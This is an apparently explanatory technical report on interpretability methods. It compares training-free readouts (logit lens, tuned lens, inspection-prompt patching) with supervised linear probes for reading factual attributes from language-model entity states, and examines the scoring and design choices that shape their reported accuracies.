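# Training-free readouts and supervised probes for factual attributes: what the comparisons show

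## Three ways to read an attribute from an entity's hidden state

A large language model represents text internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers. When the text contains a name, one of these vectors comes to encode facts about the named entity, such as a person's occupation or the country a city is in. Researchers call such a vector a hidden state, and any procedure that turns it into a named attribute is a readout. Three kinds of readout are in common use. Vocabulary projection uses the model's own output matrix to score every entry in its vocabulary against the hidden state. Inspection-prompt patching inserts the hidden state into a second piece of text designed to elicit the attribute, and the model then continues that text. A supervised probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states whose attributes they already know. Projection and patching are usually described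 as needing no training, while a probe needs labelled examples. Since 2023, several experiments have compared these methods, mostly on the same collection of facts.

Two small facts are enough to show how each method works. Ferruccio Busoni was a composer and pianist. Barcelona is in Spain.

### How facts collect at the end of a name

Models process tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021 that is still the usual test subject in this literature, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A name often takes several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

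Each token starts as a vector and then passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. A layer adds to the vector and leaves the old content in the sum. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$ the step is

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ comes from an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one token position at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the resulting vector by an output matrix $W_U$ (the "unembedding") to get one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities.

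Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Ferruccio" can't draw on the surname that follows, and the last token of "Busoni" is the first with access to the whole name. That makes it the natural place for facts about the man to gather, and there is causal evidence that they do. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements under three conditions: normally, with random noise added to the subject's tokens, and with the same noise but one clean hidden state restored. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect ran through the MLPs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeats the tracing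 on GPT-J and again finds that MLPs at the last subject token matter.

To see what the vector contains, Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring tokens for a hidden state and counted how many also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last token of the name, this share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's raw token vectors, before any layer has acted, it is 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. The measure is loose, since a word that often appears near a name may not be an attribute of the subject, but the difference is large. Using interventions, the researchers traced most of the enrichment to the early MLPs.

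The entity state is the vector at the last token of the entity's name, taken at a chosen layer. All three kinds of readout start from it.

### Vocabulary projection

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, write the whole family in one line:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, f(h))$$

We can read an attribute from the entity state $h$ by applying a map $f$, multiplying the result by the output matrix, and taking the tokens with the highest probability. If $f$ is the identity, this method is the logit lens.

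Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what the logit lens leaves out. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the model's true output from layer $\ell$ onwards is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_{\ell} + \sum_{\ell' \geq \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\, W_U$$

where $F_{\ell'}$ is whatever layer $\ell'$ adds and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. In other words it treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing, or as *U-Space* (2026) puts it, as the identity. That is tolerable when middle layers and the last layer encode things in the same coordinates, and a bad approximation when they don't. On the models BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top token was often just the input token. For Barcelona, that would mean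 getting back the tail end of the word "Barcelona".

Their remedy, the tuned lens, uses an affine map $f(h) = A_{\ell}h + b_{\ell}$, with a separate matrix and offset for each layer. Training adjusts $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$ to minimize the KL divergence between the projected distribution and the model's own final distribution. This takes 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, or some 65 million tokens of ordinary text. The text needs no labels, because the target is the model's own output. The *Patchscopes* experiments use the same name for a simpler method, a linear regression from a layer's vectors to the last layer's vectors, fitted on 10,000 text samples, so the two versions' results may differ. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the more recent Jacobian lens, which takes its map from the model's average derivative over 1,000 unlabelled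 prompts.

Geva and colleagues projected GPT-J's entity state for Busoni at layer 22. The top tokens they list include "music", "wrote", "piano", "composition", "plays", "manuscript" and "violin". These words clearly suggest a musician, but none of them is an occupation, so scoring the readout requires deciding whether "piano" counts as "pianist".

The projection formula does not take the relation as an input. A given state and map produce one ranking of the vocabulary, so the ranking for Barcelona is the same whether the researcher wants the city's country, its language or its football club. "Spain" may rank high, or it may rank below "Catalan" and "Messi" even when the method is working correctly. A researcher can restrict the scores to country names and take the highest, which specifies the relation by hand. Linear relational embeddings instead use a separate affine map for each relation,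 computed from a few example facts. Projection also scores single tokens, so a long answer like "Washington" may appear only as "Wash".

### Inspection-prompt patching

Patching lets the researcher name the relation in words. For Barcelona it goes like this. Run the model on a source prompt, any sentence that mentions the city, and save the entity state at some source layer $\ell$. Then run the model on a target prompt such as "The country of x", where "x" is a meaningless placeholder. When the computation reaches a target layer $\ell^*$, overwrite the vector at "x" with the saved one:

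$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

In the attribute experiments, $f$ is the identity, so the hidden state goes into the prompt unaltered. The model then runs its remaining layers and continues the text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues give "The largest city in x" as their example prompt, with the state for "States" from "United States" at the placeholder. They drew five source sentences for each fact from Wikipedia text, let the model generate up to 20 tokens, and counted the readout as correct if the right object appeared anywhere among them. They allowed 20 because a fluent reply does not always begin with the answer. The rule is generous to replies that list several candidates, since "Portugal, France and Spain" would count as correct for the country Barcelona is in. It can also be harsh, since a reply that calls Busoni a pianist fails if the reference answer is "composer".

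Vocabulary projection is a special case of patching. Patching a state into the last layer leaves only the output matrix to apply, so the wording of the target prompt makes no difference. When the state is patched into an earlier layer, the remaining layers process it further. This makes the method powerful, but it also makes the results hard to interpret, because those layers contain information of their own. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that later computation can add information to the patched state, and that a success therefore shows only that the model can decode the attribute from the state with the help of that computation.

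The placeholder can also interfere with the readout. Overwriting "x" at layer 10 leaves its original vectors in place at layers 1 to 9, where later tokens still attend to them. When the same team patched states for "Paris Hilton" into a description prompt in Vicuna 13B, the output moved from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels to the socialite over the first six layers. From layer 7 onwards, the model described a placeholder for a variable. As rules of thumb, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, suggest starting with the same layer for source and target, avoiding late target layers, and putting the placeholder late in the prompt. They also say that complicated prompts may need many trials before one works.

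Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every pair of source and target layers. They averaged over source layers but counted a fact as correct if at least one target layer produced the object, a rule this report calls any-layer scoring. With 28 target layers, a readout has 28 chances at each fact. If each continuation had a 5% chance of mentioning Spain by luck, and these chances were independent, at least one would do so 76% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{28}$). The chances are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but an any-layer score still shouldn't be read as the accuracy of a single procedure.

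*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports patching results for Llama 3.1 8B under two scoring rules. Patching scores 31% on countries' currencies and 73% on athletes' sports with any-layer scoring, averaged over source layers 1 to 15. It scores 9% and 22% with one fixed pair, source layer 15 into the first target layer. Part of the drop may be due to a poor choice of pair rather than the scoring rule.

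### The supervised probe

A probe ignores the model's output machinery and learns its own. The standard choice is logistic regression. For a fixed list of $K$ labels, it learns a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each label, and assigns

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

To read Barcelona's country, researchers collect entity states for other cities, label each with its country, and fit the probe's weights. They then feed in Barcelona's state and take the most probable label. To read Busoni's occupation, they do the same with people and professions. They usually train a separate probe for each layer, because the direction that encodes a fact can differ between layers. They keep the probe linear in the hope that such a simple classifier can only find what is already in the state. Control tasks test this by measuring how well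 a probe can learn arbitrary labels.

The probe has to be tested on subjects that were not in its training data. If one sentence about Barcelona is used for training and another for testing, the probe can succeed by recognising Barcelona, without detecting anything general about being in Spain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes reasoning steps and uses only two labels, guards against the same leak by keeping all the states from one question in the same fold.

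A probe cannot give an answer outside its label list. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built the list from the objects in the training data and used three-fold cross-validation, fitting on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest. Their probe scored zero on countries' capitals and largest cities. They left these relations out of the main comparison and attributed the failure to too few training examples. More examples of the same kind would not have helped much, because every country has its own capital, so when a country is in the test set its capital is missing from the list. The zeros also suggest that the folds kept all sentences about one country together, since otherwise the training data would have included some of the test countries' capitals. A probe can do better at predicting which country a city is in, because it can label a Spanish city correctly if the training data include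 another Spanish city.

### What "training-free" covers

| Readout | Labelled facts | Unlabelled text | Worded question | Layers to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | none | none | source |
| Tuned lens | none | yes, to fit the map | none | source, with one map per layer |
| Patching | none | none | yes | source and target |
| Logistic probe | yes, for every label | none | none | source, with one probe per layer |

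By this measure, patching appears to require little. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls it "fully unsupervised", though the study repeats each patch three times and filters noisy output from shallow layers. Other readers look similar to patching in use but have been trained extensively. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses 951,000 question-answer pairs to train a model to answer questions about hidden states. The model needs no labels for a new relation, but it would be odd to call it training-free.

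A less visible requirement is that somebody has to pick the layer and the wording (the last two columns of the table). The obvious way is to try several and keep the best, which requires knowing the right answers. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) made this point about ordinary prompting, with a fact-recall experiment that applies well here. It tested nine language models on 41 relations, with five examples and about a dozen candidate prompts per relation. Choosing a prompt using only the five examples gave accuracy 5 to 7 points below that of the best prompt, which earlier work had found using extra held-out examples. That choice closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2021) replied that prompts can do well without such a held-out set if the method combines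 several of them. But its method also fine-tunes the model on examples, so the result doesn't justify relying on a single hand-picked prompt.

Perez and colleagues conclude that a method tuned on held-out labels should be compared with supervised learning that uses the same total number of labels. If a researcher picks the layers and the wording for "The country of x" by checking 20 cities, the patching readout has used 20 labels and should be compared with a probe trained on 20 cities. Any-layer scoring is even less fair, because it effectively uses the answer to each test fact to pick the best target layer for that fact, which nobody could do for a fact they did not already know. The probe has no such advantage in the *Patchscopes* comparison, where only its single most probable label is scored.

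### The facts most comparisons share

Nearly all the head-to-head results come from one dataset, which Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues assembled by hand for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). It holds 47 relations and a little over 11,000 facts, each a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Twenty-six of the relations are factual and supply 9,696 of the facts. The other 21 cover common sense (the colour of a fruit), language (the past tense of a verb) and stereotypes (the gender people associate with a job). Each relation comes with a template. For example, "[person] works as a" should lead a model to name the person's occupation.

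The relations vary widely in size. Occupation has 821 people and city-to-country has 27 cities, so a probe for Busoni's profession could have plenty of training data, while one for Barcelona's country would have too little even before filtering. The standard practice is to keep only facts that the model under study already gets right when asked in text, which reduces the data further. GPT-J gets about 132 of the occupations right. It does far better on cities, getting about 18 of the 19 that remain after eight are used as worked examples in the prompt. Over all 47 relations, it gets roughly half of the facts right. Ghandeharioun and colleagues filtered in a similar way and dropped relations with fewer than 15 data points, which left 12 relations and 1,453 data points, counting several sentences per fact. Li and colleagues used six relations.

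### Accuracy, selectivity and agreement

The simplest measure of a readout is how often it returns the true object, especially when few labels are available. For example, an accurate readout of the country from Barcelona's hidden state returns Spain.

Selectivity is the extent to which a method's success depends on the intended attribute being in the state, rather than on information learned in training or a lucky guess. Patching a state for "Barcelona" into "The country of x" may produce "Spain" even if the state holds little more than the name, because the layers above the patch can recognise the name and recall the country. Li and colleagues checked for this with a text-only baseline, in which they asked the same model the question in ordinary words, without supplying the hidden state. Over six relations, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% on this baseline and 38% with patching, so a good patching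 score on these facts cannot by itself show that the attribute was in the state. The prompt's text can also pull the output away from the state, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override what a patched vector holds. A probe can also succeed without the attribute being in the state. If most people with Italian names in its training data are musicians, it can correctly label Busoni a musician from his name.

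Another measure of a readout is its agreement with the model. Hernandez and colleagues call this faithfulness and measure how often a readout's top token matches the model's own when the model is prompted with the relation. If the model wrongly gives Busoni's occupation as painter, a readout that returns "painter" is inaccurate, but it is what someone studying the model's errors would want. Training a probe on true labels pushes it towards the correct answer instead, wherever the hidden state contains any information about it. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, but that output is a prediction of the next word in running text, and after "Busoni" the next word might well be a comma.

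A design choice can therefore help on one measure and hurt on another. More labels should make a probe more accurate but also more able to learn things the model never uses. Running more of the network after the patch makes an answer easier to get, but it also makes it harder to establish where the answer came from. Some of these tradeoffs are hard to see on the shared dataset because it keeps only the facts a model already answers correctly. This selection makes the true answer and the model's answer almost necessarily the same, so a high score cannot show which of the two a readout is recovering.

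## What theory predicts about each method's limits

The design of these readouts determines the results of some comparisons, regardless of what the hidden state contains. It helps to identify these design limits before looking at any scores.

### The label-list ceiling

A supervised probe needs a fixed list of labels, which can be hard to write in advance. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the end of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers and patched it into a description prompt. The model's descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and only then to Alexander. Someone building a classifier for historical figures would not have thought to include the Great Depression as a label.

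Under cross-validation the list also puts a ceiling on accuracy, which is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher splits some cities at random into three folds, keeps all sentences about a city together, trains on two folds and tests on the third. Barcelona is in the test fold. If it is the only Spanish city in the data, "Spain" is not among the labels and the probe has to be wrong. If Seville is also in the data, the label is available whenever Seville lands in a training fold, which happens about two times in three. Add Bilbao, and the label is missing only when both other cities land in Barcelona's fold, which has a probability of about 1/9. When $k$ subjects share each object, then,

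$$\text{ceiling}(k) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{k-1}$$

This gives zero for unique objects, about two thirds for pairs and about eight ninths for triples. (Folds of equal size raise it slightly. With 27 cities in folds of nine, the ceiling for pairs is 69%.)

A researcher can raise the ceiling by using more folds or by placing subjects with the same object in different folds. Ten random folds would raise it to 90% for objects shared by two subjects. Neither change helps with unique objects such as capitals.

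Object cardinality, the mean number of subjects per object, is therefore a rough first guide to how well a probe can do on a relation. It is rough because the same mean can include many objects with only one subject. For example, ten subjects and five objects give an object cardinality of two. If every object has two subjects, the ceiling is 67%. If one object has six subjects and the other four have one each, the ceiling is about 60%, and the probe can reach it only by getting the common object right every time. In practice, accuracy should be well below the ceiling, because when each object has two subjects, the probe has to learn "Spain" from a single city.

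These limits are not inherent to linear methods. A linear relational embedding is also an affine map, but it scores its output against the whole vocabulary, so it can return an object that none of its examples contained.

### More weights than examples

Hidden states in GPT-J have 4,096 dimensions, so a logistic probe for ten occupations has 10 × 4,097 = 40,970 parameters. Six of the twelve relations in the *Patchscopes* comparison had fewer than 40 data points, which leaves fewer than 27 for training in each round.

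With so few examples, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling at all. To see why, write the $n$ training states as the rows of a matrix $H$ and append a column of ones for the offset. If the rows are linearly independent, as they generally will be when $n$ is far below 4,097, the equation

$$[\,H \;\; \mathbf{1}\,]\begin{pmatrix} w \\ b \end{pmatrix} = y$$

has a solution for every possible $y$. For each label, set $y$ to 1 for the examples that carry it and 0 for the rest. The resulting probe classifies the whole training set correctly, even if somebody assigned the labels by rolling dice. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the states encode the attribute. Control tasks turn the same observation into a test.

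Thirty states also constrain the weights for a label in only 30 directions and leave the other 4,067 free, so infinitely many probes fit the training data equally well but disagree about new entities. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with logistic regression. Once some set of weights separates the labels completely, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, fixes this.

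The strength of that penalty matters more on some datasets than on others. Gao and colleagues compared a tuned $\lambda$ with a fixed one on six models and six datasets with two labels each. Tuning added 3.5 percentage points on average over layers and 3.1 at the best layer. On a hate-speech dataset with Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average over layers from 67.6% to 75.0%. On an easy dataset about cities, both versions came within half a point of 100% at the best layer. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the data and refitted, the resulting directions had a median cosine similarity to each other of 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without.

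Tuning the penalty $\lambda$ uses up labels, though. The *RAPTOR* experiments set aside 16% of each dataset for it. With 30 labelled entities, that would leave about five for tuning, and accuracy on five examples can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. A few-shot probe may therefore perform poorly because the penalty was badly chosen, not because of the hidden state.

### Directions that the output matrix misses

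The logit lens has no weights to fit, so it avoids these problems. Its limitation is that it uses directions the model learned for another purpose. The lens ranks "Spain" above "France" when

$$(w_{\text{Spain}} - w_{\text{France}}) \cdot h > 0$$

where each $w$ is a row of the output matrix. Suppose the model marks a city's country by adding one vector to the state for Spanish cities and another for French ones. If both vectors are perpendicular to both rows, this difference in scores carries no trace of the country. A probe could still separate Barcelona from Lyon perfectly, because training lets it put weight on whatever direction distinguishes them.

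Random directions are also nearly perpendicular by default, with an expected absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)} \approx 0.012$ between two of them in $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions. Something in training must therefore align a fact's direction with its output row.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. The task was to count the animals of one kind in a short passage. Garcia averaged the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, which also have 4,096 dimensions, over the places where the passage mentioned the animal. A ridge regression probe predicted the count from these averages with an R² of 0.997. The logit lens, choosing among the number tokens from 1 to 20, was right at most 23.4% of the time on the same states. The benchmark used six counts equally often, so always answering with one of them would score about 17%.

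R² and accuracy are different measures, and the model never computes that average. But the gap also appears at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. There the lens's accuracy peaked at 41.6%, while a probe's rounded predictions were correct for 96.0% of a similar set of prompts with counts from one to nine.

The geometry fits the explanation. The absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the number rows averaged 0.016 and stayed at or below 0.032 in every layer, against 0.013 for random directions. Directions found by two other methods, differences of means and principal components, came out at about 0.04. That is three times the random value, but still tiny. Retraining only the nine digit rows of the output matrix raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, which is hard to explain if the count was missing from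 the state. (The same repair scored zero when the model could generate freely.)

The size of this gap on counting shouldn't be assumed to hold for factual recall. Qwen3-8B was bad at counting, whereas the shared dataset keeps only facts that a model answers correctly. The correct answer's output row must therefore produce the highest score by the time the model answers. Garcia also found tasks without the problem. The lens read sums such as 3 + 4 correctly 95% of the time, and on multiple-choice questions the probe's directions had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the rows for the answer letters.

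The mechanism is still relevant to facts, because the entity state usually sits where the attribute is not the next word. Garcia argues that training pulls each output row towards the average state that comes just before its token. For digits, those states come mostly from dates and numbered lists. For "Spain", they would come from positions where "Spain" is the next word, which is usually not the case at the last token of "Barcelona". A correcting map can rotate the state before projection, but what it recovers depends on its training target, which for the tuned lens is again the next word.

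In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue more optimistically that any feature picked up by attention or the output matrix must occupy the same linear subspace in every context, because both read the residual stream linearly. They used the model's own vector for a word like "France" as the direction for the concept, and classified phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower" by projecting onto it. In LLaMA3-8B, this reached 83% on five countries and 80% on four companies without any training, but these figures are for the best single attention head, and finding that head requires labels.

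The theorem doesn't justify the logit lens, because it allows a feature to lie along any weighted combination of output rows. With tens of thousands of rows in 4,096 dimensions, such combinations can produce practically every direction. The experiment suggests only that a label-free linear readout can work if its reference directions come from hidden states instead of the output matrix.

### What the remaining layers can compute

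The lens and the probe are both linear in the hidden state, so both miss an attribute that the state encodes nonlinearly. In a small example, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual output matrix. That network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe trained on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged its numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs.

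Inspection-prompt patching does not require the attribute to be encoded linearly. A state patched into GPT-J at layer 3 still passes through 25 more layers, which may be able to retrieve the country even if the state encodes little more than Barcelona's name. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, no further information from the source prompt can enter after the patch, so the answer has to come from the state, the target prompt and the model's weights.

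Patching can fail when the state is inserted at a late layer, because it then bypasses the MLPs that do most of the recall. Patching also can't recover a fact the model never learned, such as a composer's birthplace, although a probe might still predict the country from the form of the name.

### Is the information there at all?

It would be convenient to have a more basic test, one that establishes whether a state contains an attribute regardless of the method used to read it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that such a test would be pointless. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

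$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence $S$ can increase its information about a property $T$. If the model also gives every sentence a different representation $R$, an observer could in principle recover the sentence from its representation, so no information is lost either. The representation then holds exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does, $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$, and we know this without running a probe.

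Pimentel and colleagues were writing about BERT, an earlier kind of language model, and had to assume that its representations are all different. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding claim for GPT-type models, that different prompts give different final-layer states at the last token, except for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

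Since a token's state depends only on the text up to that point, the state at the end of "Ferruccio Busoni" identifies the name, and so contains all the information the name does about his occupation. The proof also applies to a model with random weights. That model has learned nothing about composers, but by this measure its state for Busoni is as informative as a trained model's. The measure is therefore of little use for finding out what a model learned in training.

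Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Their experiments show how loose such bounds can be. They compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context, which in theory cannot hold more information about a word's part of speech than BERT does. Yet their estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by 4.2% in Turkish, despite nearly 38,000 training words. They attributed this to the finite training data, and thirty labelled entities are a much weaker basis for an estimate.

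The usual reply is that probing measures how easily a reader can extract a property, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves end by urging the field to study that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. Fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest expected log loss that any of them achieves when predicting $Y$ from $X$. The usable information is then

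$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means predicting without seeing $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, it is R² up to a scale factor, so the 0.997 in the counting study is a measure of this kind.

Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies this idea to language models, whose layers, like decryption, make properties of the text available to simple probes. On this view, the trained model differs from the random one because a linear probe can extract the occupation from the trained model's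 state but not from the random model's.

The definition also explains how the three methods can disagree about the same state without any being wrong. The logit lens is a single fixed linear reader. Training a probe uses labelled examples to choose one reader from all the linear readers over its label list. Patching uses the model's upper layers as a nonlinear reader, and those layers store many facts.

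### The pattern to expect

Patching should easily outperform the probe on relations where almost every subject has its own object, such as countries and their capitals. That would be weak evidence about what the hidden states contain, because the probe's label list would make it fail regardless. The probe should do best where many subjects share a few objects, as with athletes and their sports, because its maximum possible accuracy is then close to 100% and each label has plenty of examples.

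Patching's lead should be largest when the state comes from an early layer, before the model has encoded the attribute in a form a linear readout can use, and should shrink at later source layers. The logit lens should trail on most relations because the attribute is rarely the next word after a name. A map fitted to the relation should close more of that gap than one fitted to next-word prediction.

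Comparisons are most informative when none of the handicaps applies, which requires many subjects per object, hundreds of labels, and a single pair of patching layers that the researcher fixes beforehand. If patching still beat a well-tuned probe under those conditions, either the hidden state would hold the attribute in a form that linear probes miss, or the model's upper layers would be supplying the attribute.

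## Accuracy contests on the same facts

The accuracy comparison between patching and probes comes from an experiment that Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran on GPT-J. They started with 33 factual and commonsense relations from the shared dataset. After removing the facts that GPT-J gets wrong and the smallest relations, they had 12 relations with 1,453 data points. For each fact, they used five Wikipedia passages, each cut to a window of at most 20 tokens.

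The table gives their results in percent, averaged over all source layers. The rows are in order of patching's lead.

| Relation | Probe | Patching | Patching's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 | +58.7 |
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | +42.8 |
| Tool used for a task | 10.1 | 48.1 | +38.0 |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | +35.5 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | +33.3 |
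| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | +18.1 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 63.2 | +4.3 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | +0.9 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | +0.6 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | −3.7 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | −7.5 |
| Object's superclass | 65.6 | 54.8 | −10.8 |

By the paper's count, patching is significantly more accurate on the top six relations, and the probe is significantly more accurate on one, object superclass (the general category a thing belongs to). The other five show no significant difference. The unweighted average accuracy over the twelve relations is 55.5% for patching and 38.0% for the probe.

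An appendix adds seven relations on which the probe scored zero, including countries' capitals and largest cities, people's fathers and superheroes' archenemies. Patching's accuracy on them ranges from 13.6% for people's workplaces to 67.8% for largest cities. The probe's standard deviation over layers is also zero, so it got every case wrong at every layer, which would be expected if the answers were missing from its label list. Leaving these relations out of the main table helped the probe, since patching would have won 13 of 19 with them included.

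Patching's lead over the probe also depends on the layer. Patching consistently beat the probe with states from early layers and matched or beat it in the middle layers. Almost all the cases where it fell behind came from late layers. In conference slides on the same work, Ghandeharioun and colleagues add that the probe may do better in late layers when a relation is easy and has few classes. They suggest that late states shift towards predicting the next token, which makes the attribute harder to recover. Another possible reason is that patching inserts a late state unchanged into earlier layers that never processed such vectors in training, whereas the researchers fit a new probe for every layer. A learned map between layers might fix that, but they left it for future work.

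### How far the wins follow the labels

Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not report how many examples or labels each relation had. Li and colleagues, who generated their data with the same code, give example counts for six of the relations. Those counts total 3,636, more than twice the GPT-J total for all twelve relations, so the GPT-J counts must have been lower, but the order of the relations by size is probably similar.

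| Relation | Examples in the later study | Probe on GPT-J | Patching's lead on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 5.1 | +58.7 |
| Country's currency | 128 | 17.7 | +33.3 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 17.5 | +0.9 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 58.9 | +4.3 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 53.8 | −7.5 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 75.9 | −3.7 |

The probe improves almost in step with the amount of data, so patching's lead shrinks. Six relations are too few to separate the effect of more data from the effect of shared objects, because the large relations are also the ones in which many subjects share an object.

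The constellation row is an outlier. Patching is only 18.4% accurate there, although GPT-J answers all of these questions correctly in text. A shortage of labels can't explain this, because patching needs none. Either the state at the end of a star's name is a poor starting point for recalling the constellation, or the prompt was bad.

The label list doesn't explain all of patching's wins. It could account for those where most subjects have an object of their own, which is true of company CEOs (other linear methods also read them poorly) and roughly true of currencies, tools and foods. But patching also wins by 18 points on substance phase, which has only three labels (solid, liquid and gas), and doubles the probe's score on the outside colour of fruit, which also has few possible values.

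Small samples may account for part of this. Both relations could easily be among the six with fewer than 40 data points. If every fact kept its five passages, 40 data points would mean eight facts, and with three-fold cross-validation the probe would have to learn to recognise "red" from about five fruits. The probe's accuracy on outside colour also barely changes with depth (the standard deviation across layers is 3.1 points). A classifier that had learned little more than the most common colour would produce a similarly flat curve. The other likely cause is the scoring rule, which is most lenient when the possible answers are few and familiar.

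### Rules that help patching, and one that hurts it

Scoring generated answers requires some leniency. In a worked example from their slides, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the hidden state for the name of Thurman Munson, a Yankees baseball player, into a prompt about the position an athlete plays. The model continued with "the Yankees' catcher, was the most important position on the field". Munson was a catcher, and the mention of his team shows that the model had identified him. A rule that checked only the first token would have marked this answer wrong, because the first token is "the".

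The 20-token window is therefore reasonable for one continuation. But any-layer scoring applies it to 28 continuations per state, so the right word can appear at any of up to 560 token positions. A probe allowed 28 guesses at a substance's phase would score 100%, because there are only three possible labels.

The selection of facts also favours patching. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept a fact if GPT-J produced the object within 20 tokens when given the relation's prompt with the subject's name typed in. Patching uses the same sort of prompt and 20-token rule, but with a hidden state in place of the name. When the name is a single token, such as "Japan", patching its first-layer state back into the first layer is nearly the same as typing the name. The filter therefore selects facts on which early-layer patching should succeed. It gives the probe no comparable help and reduces the number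 of training examples.

Averaging accuracy over source layers puts patching at a disadvantage, because its accuracy usually varies more with the layer than the probe's does. For the inside colour of fruit, the standard deviation over layers is 18.7 points for patching and 6.6 for the probe. The average also includes late layers, where patching declines. In practice, someone reading an attribute from a hidden state would choose a layer that works well. The probe's leads on superclass, sport and position might shrink or disappear if each method could use its best layer.

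### What the significance test measures

The claim of six wins rests on a paired t-test for each relation. At every layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the difference $d$ between the two methods' accuracies, and then compute

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{L}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation and $L$ the number of layers. Because they run twelve tests, they require a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

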